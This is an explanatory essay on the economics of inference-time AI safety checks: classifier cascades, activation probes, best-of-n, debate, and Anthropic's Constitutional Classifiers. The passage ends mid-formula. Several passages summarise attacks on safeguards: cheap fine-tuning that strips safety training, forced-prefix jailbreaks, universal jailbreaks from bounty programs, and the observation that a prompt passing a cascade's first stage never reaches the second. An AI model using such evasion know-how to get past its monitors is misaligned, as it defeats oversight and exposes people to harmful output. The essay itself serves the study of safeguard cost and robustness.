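# Does cheap inference shrink the cost of inference-time safety techniques?

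## Which safety techniques spend compute every time a model is used?

Inference-time safety techniques make an AI system safer by doing extra computation whenever someone uses it. A second model may check an answer before the user sees it. The system may generate several answers and keep one, or have two models argue opposite sides before a judge. These techniques don't change the model that serves the user, and the operator pays for the extra computation on every request. Running a model at a given level of ability has been getting several times cheaper each year, so methods that looked extravagant a few years ago may no longer seem so expensive. Their cost depends on how language models process and generate text.

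### Reading, writing and remembering

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Models read and write text as tokens, which average about four characters, or roughly three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Providers charge one price for each token a model reads (input) and a higher price for each token it writes (output). Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model listed in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (August 31, 2026).

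The gap comes from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that inference has two stages. The model first processes all of the input in parallel (prefill), then generates its output one token at a time (decode), because each new token depends on the ones before it. At both stages, the chips have to fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. For Kimi K2.6, the open model Epoch AI uses as an example, that means moving about 500 gigabytes. One fetch serves thousands of input tokens during prefill but produces only one token per user during decode, after which the chips must fetch the weights again. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this leaves the arithmetic units idle while they wait for memory.

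Providers reduce the waste by batching: they serve many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic, for a model that runs on one chip and answers short prompts:

$$\text{chip-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $p$ the bytes per weight, $b$ the number of requests in the batch, $B$ the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The left-hand term is the time spent fetching weights, and the right-hand term is the time spent calculating. The left-hand term shrinks as the batch grows, and the two are equal at around 300 requests on an Nvidia H100 chip with 16-bit weights. Providers often run smaller batches because users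 also want speed. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses about 17% of the chips' arithmetic capacity when generating output and probably 50% or more when processing input, so an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token.

As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these results so that the model can continue from a text without reading it again. A provider can also keep the cache between requests. For its most capable generally available model, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only $0.20 per million input tokens read from the cache, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*. Only the model that computed a KV cache can use it, so a safety check by a different model requires that model to read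 the whole conversation from the start.

Epoch AI models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At Fable 5.2 prices, the input costs 6.4 cents and the output 4 cents, for a total of 10.4 cents. Input is cheaper per token, but there is usually much more of it, so a technique that only processes input can still be expensive.

### Paying once and paying every time

Much safety work happens before anyone uses a model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff work with the people who train its models so that Claude learns to decline help with harmful illegal activities and recognize attempts to create malicious code. OpenAI's reasoning models learn its safety policies directly during training, a method that the company's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls deliberative alignment.

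Safety training is a one-time expense, but the total cost of checking every request grows with use. If safety training costs $F$ dollars and the model then answers $Q$ requests, training costs $F/Q$ per request, which approaches zero as $Q$ grows. A check that costs $c$ dollars per request costs $cQ$ in total, and $Q$ is very large. Anthropic writes that its classifiers must be able to process trillions of tokens, and Erdil notes that the cumulative cost of running language models has become comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases exceeds it. A safety method that makes inference 10% more expensive therefore increases one of an AI company's largest expenses by 10%.

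Companies spend this compute because training alone does not reliably prevent harmful answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) states that current techniques for training models to reject harmful queries are not robust enough to rely on alone. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites failures in older models. One team of researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it for $0.20. Another team got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 every time by forcing the answer to begin with a few compliant words.

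In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) called alignment "a training-time problem" because, they argued, an unaligned agent's behavior and incentives are difficult to fix after the fact. Their concern still applies to inference-time checks, since a checker can stop a bad answer without making the model any less likely to produce another.

The two kinds of spending are sometimes hard to separate. A classifier costs money to train before it checks anything. A model that learned its safety policies through deliberative alignment reasons about what is safe each time it answers, so some of the tokens it writes are a recurring safety expense, though they are probably recorded as ordinary service costs.

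### What each technique does

The guarded model is the one that serves the user, and a checker is any model or classifier that judges the guarded model's inputs, outputs or actions. Some of the techniques below guard against misuse by users, and others against bad behavior by the model itself or factual errors.

Classifier cascades mainly defend against misuse, such as a user who wants help with a weapon and has found a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the model's safety training. A classifier labels text as harmful or harmless. Running a good classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a cascade first screens everything with a classifier that needs less and passes only the suspicious cases to the better one. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms, because its flags lead to a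 second check rather than a refusal. The share of harmless cases that a checker wrongly flags is its false positive rate, and the share of traffic that one stage passes to the next is the escalation rate. When the last stage flags a request, the system can refuse it or use a fallback, which means handing it to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for many of the biology and cybersecurity queries that users send to Fable 5.2.

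The front stage can be an activation probe instead of a language model. A probe is a very small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes as input the internal numbers the guarded model has already computed while answering. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe scores each prompt. The system lets through prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. If the front stage uses a fraction $a$ of the guarded model's compute, the back stage uses a fraction $A$, and a fraction $e$ of prompts is escalated, the cascade uses $a + eA$ of the guarded model's compute. With made-up values of $a$ = 5%, $A$ = 100% and $e$ = 10%, that is 15%.

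A reasoning checker, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy and a piece of content, then writes out its reasoning before classifying the content. An ordinary classifier instead learns the rules from thousands of examples that people have labeled, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes, whereas the operator of a reasoning checker can simply edit the policy. The policy can cover users' requests or the guarded model's replies, so the technique can guard against both misuse and bad behavior by the model. Each check generates text as well as reading it, and generating text costs more.

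Best-of-n works on the guarded model's own answers. The model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model (a model trained to score answers by how good or safe people would judge them) scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \le n} R(x, y_i)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the $i$-th answer and $R$ the reward model's score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) classes this as inference-time alignment, because it aims to improve the model's behavior without touching its parameters. The target is bad behavior by the model. In its plain form the method makes the same $n$ calls for every prompt, however harmless, and *AdaBoN* (2025) criticizes it for exactly this.

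Resampling also guards against bad behavior, but it starts with a single answer. If a checker rejects that answer, the system draws another. If the checker rejects each answer independently with probability $r$, the model writes an average of $1/(1-r)$ answers per request. That average is 1.01 when the checker rejects one answer in a hundred and 2 when it rejects half. Operators can combine resampling's pass-or-fail check with best-of-n. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies pipelines that draw several answers, drop those that fail a safety model and return the highest-scoring answer that remains.

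The self-consistency check is meant to catch factual errors. The system asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of error. This requires no second model, only some way to compare the answers, but the answers must be of a kind that can agree or disagree. Qiu and colleagues observe that safety-related questions are typically open-ended, so a majority vote has no fixed answers to count.

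Debate is meant for answers that the judge could not check alone, whether they contain honest mistakes or deception. In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's flaws. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about the passport or the expedited service beforehand, because the agents bring them up.

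Irving and colleagues first proposed debate as a training method. They write that after training, the agents can stop once they have stated their answers, which would add almost no compute per use. They also mention that agents could simulate debates after training to strengthen their answers, which would take extra compute for every question.

### The multipliers before any savings

Overhead is the compute a safety technique uses, as a percentage of the compute used to serve the guarded model. An overhead of 100% doubles the total, so the multiplier is two. The table gives the multiplier for each technique in its most naive form, without a cascade, a small checker or any attempt to skip easy cases.

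| Technique | Guards against | Extra computation | Naive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier as large as the guarded model, run on all traffic | Misuse | Reads every exchange | About 2 on the total |
| Reasoning checker of the same size | Misuse, bad behavior | Reads policy and exchange, writes its reasoning | About 2 on the total, more if it reasons at length |
| Best-of-n | Bad behavior | Writes n answers, scores each | n on writing |
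| Resampling | Bad behavior | Checks every answer, rewrites rejected ones | 1/(1 − r) on writing, plus the checker |
| Self-consistency check with k answers | Factual error | Writes k answers, compares them | k on writing |
| Debate with t turns | Errors and deception the judge cannot spot alone | Writes t statements, which the opponent and judge read | t on writing |

The request of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 10.4 cents. A checker with the same prices as the guarded model that reads the whole exchange and replies with one word adds about 7.2 cents, or 69%. If it also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it adds 11.2 cents, or 108%. A cost multiplier of about 2 is a fair round number for both, and Kramár and colleagues likewise say that a comparably capable checker could double the cost. Best-of-n costs less than its multiplier suggests. With eight answers, the guarded model writes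 eight times as much, but it can read the prompt once and keep it in the KV cache, so it costs a little less than four times as much, before any charge for scoring.

A falling token price lowers the dollar cost of these techniques, but if all tokens get cheaper by the same proportion, the multipliers don't change. At a tenth of today's prices, the reasoning checker and the answer it checks would each cost about one cent per request, and the overhead would still be 108%. The effect also depends on which price falls. The fixed-capability price is the cost of reaching a given level of performance with whichever model is cheapest at the time, and the frontier price is the cost of using the strongest model available. If a checker needs only a fixed level of skill, its cost falls with the fixed-capability price while users keep paying the frontier price for the model it guards, so the overhead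 shrinks. If the checker has to keep pace with the guarded model, the operator pays the frontier price for both, and the full multiplier still applies.

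## How fast is inference getting cheaper, and does the saving reach the safety bill?

The price of a given level of AI capability is falling about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). At that rate, a safety check that costs a dollar today will cost less than a cent in two years. Whether an operator's total safety bill also falls depends on which models the operator needs and how much people use them.

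### The price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% in January 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent per question, a 725-fold drop.

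That example works out to about 80-fold a year, far above the average fall of 47% per quarter, which compounds to 13-fold a year. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The fall in price for a given level of performance also slows with time, from a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology push the price down.

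Safety checks may not get the full benefit of the 13-fold average price drop. If a checker only needs an ability that models have had for years, its price is already falling more slowly.

An academic estimate comes out somewhat lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the price of taking the whole test, so a model that charges little per token but writes at great length doesn't look cheaper than it is. They then fitted the equation

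$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2 t + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $i$ is the model, $t$ the date and $\epsilon_{it}$ an error term. The logit transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The number they wanted was $\beta_2$, which measures how fast the price changes once the score is held fixed. For their main results they kept only models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything released earlier, because a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest.

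The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a given score, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses where space allows. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, with hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
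| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The software result is based on 13 price points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall.

The right-hand columns separate the causes. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price mostly reflects better technology. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better hardware lowers the cost of the same performance by 30% a year. Dividing the open-weight trend by that improvement left about a threefold fall in price per year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and more efficient model designs. Epoch AI's more recent data show a similar hardware trend, with AI chip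 performance per dollar growing an estimated 49% a year since 2023.

This breakdown matters for safety spending because a laboratory that runs its own checker pays for chips and electricity but not a profit margin. Dividing the trend for all models by the open-weight trend leaves a factor of about 1.2 a year for science and 2.5 for mathematics, which may reflect shrinking margins, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. If margins are shrinking, customers who buy a checker get that part of the saving, but a laboratory checking its own traffic doesn't. Its costs would fall closer to 4.6-fold a year, from hardware and algorithms together. Nils Lehr raised a related doubt in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, where he noted that AI companies have been running at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors.

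Gundlach and colleagues also split the science benchmark by score. The price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. That fits the slowdown Roodman and Bye found, and suggests that simple checkers won't soon be free. A tenfold fall takes about 11 months at 13-fold a year, but more than four years at 1.7-fold.

The 13-fold and 5- to 10-fold figures don't conflict, because the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks. Both are far below the top of an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which found token prices falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year at a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that estimate's use of prices per token, which missed the fact that newer models write more tokens. A fall of 5- to 13-fold a year seems a reasonable assumption for moderately demanding tasks, with slower progress for easy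 ones.

### Why the strongest models don't get cheaper

The best available models, however, have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The price per token was generally falling, but the record holders were larger models that wrote far more tokens before answering. In the paper's example, if tokens get 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the record costs 10 times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

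The range of 3- to 18-fold is rough, because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record in this dataset and the data stop in November 2025. Record attempts on hard exams are also weak evidence about everyday requests, for which a model may not think at length. Still, any buyer who always wants the strongest model spends part of each saving on a bigger model or on more thinking.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, thinks this pattern will last. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that most of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to make good use of a longer chain of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. The company pays for RL once, but the longer reasoning adds to the cost every time the model is used.

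Ord's central estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much RL training (100 times 100).

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord then looked for the effect in the cost of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. He used data from METR, an organization that measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a skilled human would need. He divided the agent's cost for such a task by the task's length to get an hourly rate. At their cheapest, agents ranged from 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok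 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 for o3. Near the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Agents that could handle longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates.

Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but it seems weaker than that. The chart includes only a few models, and METR estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from the price of o1, which was expensive. The method also divides an agent's full budget by the length of task it could finish half the time. Many successful attempts cost much less than the budget, so the hourly rates are probably too high and their trend is hard to trust.

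Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new abilities often need a lot of inference at first, but that this need doesn't last. Developers reduce the cost by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), generating each token with less computation, teaching models to reason more concisely and moving to better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scoring about 27% took OpenAI's o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 only 5 million that December. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, even though each token had become more expensive. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task an AI can first do for $50,000 might cost $500 two years later.

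The reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the slopes are estimated from a handful of points, and better training algorithms can more than double the slope of an RL curve. Epoch AI also gives caveats about its own trend. Very small models may never have strong general abilities, however well developers distill them, and distilled models seem to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Attackers look for the unusual inputs on which a brittle safety checker fails, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may not match it as a checker.

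Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different prices. Ord is right, or at least was through 2025, that the newest abilities are expensive when they first appear, and Epoch AI is right that their price then falls quickly. A safety check's share of the bill depends on how these prices compare. If the guarded model stays expensive because it thinks longer and longer, as Ord expects, that would be bad for users of frontier AI, but a checker of fixed ability would become a smaller part of the bill.

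### When chips are scarce

In 2026, operators often couldn't buy more compute at the going price, although the argument so far has assumed they always can. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about 10-fold. It expected a shortage of compute soon, with the price of frontier access rising and everyday users moving to smaller models. The comparison is uncertain because a tenfold rise in tokens needs fewer chips if the tokens come from small models, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are.

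Supply has since grown faster than that forecast, at least for some uses. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply in November 2026.

Anthropic has faced a shortage of compute. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When demand exceeds the capacity in its long-term contracts, Anthropic buys short-term compute at a higher price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put those purchases at $5.0 billion in one quarter. Customers noticed the shortage too. The analyst Nick Patience reported in November that, in the previous 30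 days, usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

Under these conditions, the real cost of a safety check is whatever else the chips could have done. Suppose an operator has a fixed number of chips and all of them are busy. If safety has an overhead of $o$, written as a fraction, the share of the chips left for serving users is

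$$\frac{1}{1+o}$$

An overhead of 20% leaves 83% of the chips for users, and an overhead of 2% leaves 98%. Cutting the overhead from 20% to 2% would therefore let the operator serve about 18% more requests with the same chips, whatever the token price. If a company is turning customers away and its checks still occupy a sixth of its chips, it can't serve more customers just because each check costs a tenth of what it did last year.

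The chips might not go to customers, either. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development, so safety checks compete for chips with the training of new models as well as with paying use. If serving cost $3 billion, a 20% overhead on serving would come to $600 million in six months, or about 7% of the company's total compute spending.

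Chip rents and token prices can move in opposite directions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chips rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company paying those rents would have had to generate about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour of chip time to keep the same margin. More efficient models and thinner margins may each explain part of the gap.

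The shortage may be easing. Parekh also says that SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. Investors have started to worry about a glut. In a glut, idle chips could run safety checks for little more than the cost of electricity, and the case for extensive checking would be much stronger than it was for most of 2026.

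### The share of the bill

The overhead of a checker depends on four quantities besides the price of its own tokens. If the operator checks a fraction $f$ of requests, then

$$\text{overhead} = f \times \frac{T_s \times p_s}{T_b \times p_b}$$

where $T_s$ is the number of tokens the checker processes per check and $p_s$ is their average price, while $T_b$ and $p_b$ are the same quantities for the guarded model. The numerator is the cost of one check, and the denominator is the cost of one request. An equal fall in $p_s$ and $p_b$ cancels out.

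More generally, if $f$ stays the same while the cost of a check is multiplied by $k_s$ and the cost of a request by $k_b$, the overhead is multiplied by $k_s/k_b$. Cheaper inference therefore shrinks the overhead only when the cost of a check falls by a larger percentage than the cost of a request.

When the guarded model reasons for longer, a checker that only reads adds a smaller percentage to the bill, because reading tokens costs less than writing them. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, an ordinary request costs 10.4 cents, and a checker that replies with one word adds 69%. If the guarded model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the request costs 46.4 cents. A checker that reads everything, including the reasoning, then adds 14.4 cents, or 31%, while one that skips the reasoning adds 7.2 cents, or 16%. The percentage doesn't fall in the same way if the checker also has to reason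 for longer.

### Three ways the saving can go

If a request costs 2 cents and a safety check adds 0.4 cents, the overhead is 20%. Over a billion requests, the operator spends $20 million on serving users and $4 million on safety. If use then grows twentyfold, to 20 billion requests, while inference at a fixed level of ability gets ten times cheaper, the new safety bill depends on what the operator does with the cheaper inference.

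| | Cost of a request | Cost of a check | Overhead | Serving bill | Safety bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 1 billion requests | 2 cents | 0.4 cents | 20% | $20 million | $4 million |
| Both prices fall tenfold | 0.2 cents | 0.04 cents | 20% | $40 million | $8 million |
| Only the checker gets cheaper | 2 cents | 0.04 cents | 2% | $400 million | $8 million |
| The checker has to match the guarded model | 2 cents | 0.4 cents | 20% | $400 million | $80 million |

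**Both prices fall tenfold.** The operator keeps offering the same level of ability and passes the saving on to users. The check now costs only 0.04 cents, but that is still a fifth of what the request costs. The total safety bill doubles because use grew faster than the price fell. Operators can tell whether their own bill will rise or fall by dividing the growth in use by the fall in price. Spending on AI has been growing even though tokens are getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending is nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and growing about fourfold a year, though that total includes research. If the part spent on serving users grows at the same rate and the overhead stays at 20%, the safety bill will also grow about fourfold a year.

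**Only the checker gets cheaper.** Here the operator keeps selling its newest model at the same price per request, while the checker needs only a fixed level of ability. The overhead falls from 20% to 2%. The safety bill is $8 million, the same as when both prices fall, but the serving bill is ten times larger than in that case. People could fairly disagree about whether safety has become cheap, since the company spends twice as much on it as before but a much smaller share of its serving bill.

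This is the most hopeful case, and it assumes that the price of a frontier request holds steady and that a checker of fixed ability remains good enough. If the price had halved, as Anthropic's token prices roughly did in the fall of 2026, the overhead would have fallen to 4% instead of 2%. Users also ask newer models about harder subjects, attackers invent new tricks, and a model that can write a subtle flaw into a program may produce answers that an old checker can't judge. If the checker catches less as a result, the lower overhead is worth little.

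**The checker has to match the guarded model.** A weaker checker may not be able to evaluate a difficult program or a long chain of scientific reasoning, so the operator upgrades both models together and pays the frontier price for both. Running a checker this strong on every request would cost far more than 20% of what the guarded model costs. An operator could keep the average at 0.4 cents per request by running a 2-cent check on one request in five. Cheaper inference does not lower the checker's share of the cost, because it makes both models cheaper. If use grows twentyfold and the average checking cost stays the same, the safety bill rises from $4 million to $80 million.

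Many real checkers will fall somewhere between a fixed level of ability and a full match with the guarded model. An operator might accept a checker that is always one step behind, for example. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost. Moving the check to a mid-tier model would cut an overhead of 20% to about 3%, but the less capable checker might miss the worst cases. The saving also comes only once, because the overhead is still about 3% when the next flagship arrives and the operator upgrades the checker to the next mid-tier model.

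The same reasoning applies to a checker that stays a fixed amount of time behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If frontier requests hold their price and the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, a checker with last year's ability costs a thirteenth as much as one with this year's. An operator who accepted a one-year lag would immediately cut a 20% overhead to about 1.5%, and it would stay there as long as the lag did.

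### What each technique needs to be true

A classifier cascade relies on the optimistic assumption that recognizing a dangerous request takes much less ability than answering it, and will continue to as models improve. The cascade also keeps $f$ small for its more expensive stage. An activation probe goes further, adding almost no token cost of its own. The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers has fallen from about 25% to about 1%, but we can't tell from the formula alone how much of that drop came from cheaper tokens.

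A reasoning checker has a larger $T_s$, and whether its share falls depends on how strong it must be relative to the guarded model. If a small model with a clear written policy is accurate enough, the checker's price can fall while the guarded model's stays the same. If checking the guarded model's reasoning requires a model of the same strength, the operator will have to save money by checking less often.

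For best-of-n and the self-consistency check, the guarded model writes the extra answers, so $p_s$ and $p_b$ are the same price by definition. A fall in token prices therefore can't change the multiplier on writing, although a separate reward model could get cheaper on its own. These methods become a smaller part of the bill only if fewer answers are enough or if the operator uses them on fewer requests. Resampling is designed to run on only some requests.

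In debate, the debaters probably have to be about as capable as the guarded model to find the flaws in its answers, so their share of the bill doesn't shrink. The judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, so a model judge can get cheaper as the price of a fixed level of capability falls. But the debaters' statements make up most of a debate, which limits the saving, and if the judge is human, cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of judging.

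## How did safety classifiers fall from about a quarter of inference cost to about one percent?

Most of the fall came from running the compute-intensive classifier on fewer conversations. More efficient models helped less, and cheaper chips didn't contribute because Anthropic measured the overhead in compute rather than dollars. Between February 2025 and January 2026, the company's researchers published enough detail to estimate what each step saved.

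### The first version

A Constitutional Classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tunes to recognize a narrow class of dangerous content, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is named after a "constitution" that researchers write, which is a list of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the constitution to generate large numbers of sample prompts and answers for training the classifier.

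The system that Anthropic announced in February 2025 had two of these classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. Over two months, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing an earlier prototype for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical.

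The updated version was much closer to being practical to deploy. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In a week-long public demo, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four of them still got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

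Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to inference costs, because Haiku costs about a quarter as much to run and has to read everything. This accounts for the 23.7% overhead. To reduce it, Anthropic could use a smaller classifier, run it on less traffic, or avoid repeating work the guarded model had already done.

### Reusing the guarded model's work

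In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated work. By the time the guarded model starts to answer, it has computed activations, the internal numbers a probe reads, at every layer for every token of the prompt.

The researchers tested two ways of using the guarded model's existing activations. One was the activation probe, and the other was a copy of the model's last layer retrained as a classifier, which adds only one layer to run. They checked only prompts, partly because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers that used between 0.6% and 25% of the guarded model's compute.

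The retrained layer, with about 4% overhead, did slightly better than the separate classifier with 25% overhead. The best probe, with about 0.1% overhead, did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% overhead. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the 4% and 0.1% are illustrative, but one layer or one weighted sum must take far less compute than a whole second model.

A probe produces a score for every token, and the way it combines them matters a lot. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because one dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. The researchers got better results from a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

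$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score for token $t$ and $m_t$ is the running average. The probe's score for the whole prompt is the highest value of $m_t$.

Cunningham and colleagues then used the cheap methods as a first stage before a classifier as large as the guarded model, which cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Some pairs were more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms.

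The weakness of this work is that nobody attacked the new classifiers directly. The jailbreaks in the test set came from attacks on other systems. A probe might be easier to fool once attackers can practice on it, and a cascade makes that worse because a prompt that gets past the first stage never reaches the second.

### A better classifier that cost more

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published Constitutional Classifiers++, which they did test against people trying to break it. Their first change raised the inference cost by replacing the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that judges the answer in light of the prompt. They made this change because further attacks on the 2025 design had exposed weaknesses in judging the prompt and the answer separately. The exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in small batches as Claude writes it, using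 the KV cache to avoid rereading the conversation for each batch.

A fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku did all the classification, including checking the answers, which a smaller model had done in the old design. This change raised compute by 50%.

To measure robustness, the researchers offered bounties of up to $35,000 and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities". These are attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the two separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. Some successful attacks also made the model less capable, with two of them lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, from 74% to 49% and 32%.

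### The arithmetic of a cascade

The next step was to stop running the full classifier on everything. The researchers built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was an internal model about a third as large and as expensive. The first stage read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it. If running the second stage on everything costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

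$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77%, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if the second stage had cost nothing, the total would therefore have fallen by less than a quarter. The larger saving still available was in the first stage, where the classifier read everything.

OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but its first stage only identifies the topic, such as biology, and passes those conversations to a checker that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts. Identifying a topic is simpler, but it means escalating all biology conversations, including students' harmless questions, to catch the occasional attack.

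### Replacing the first stage with a probe

The researchers replaced the first stage with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the guarded model. For each token it computes

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

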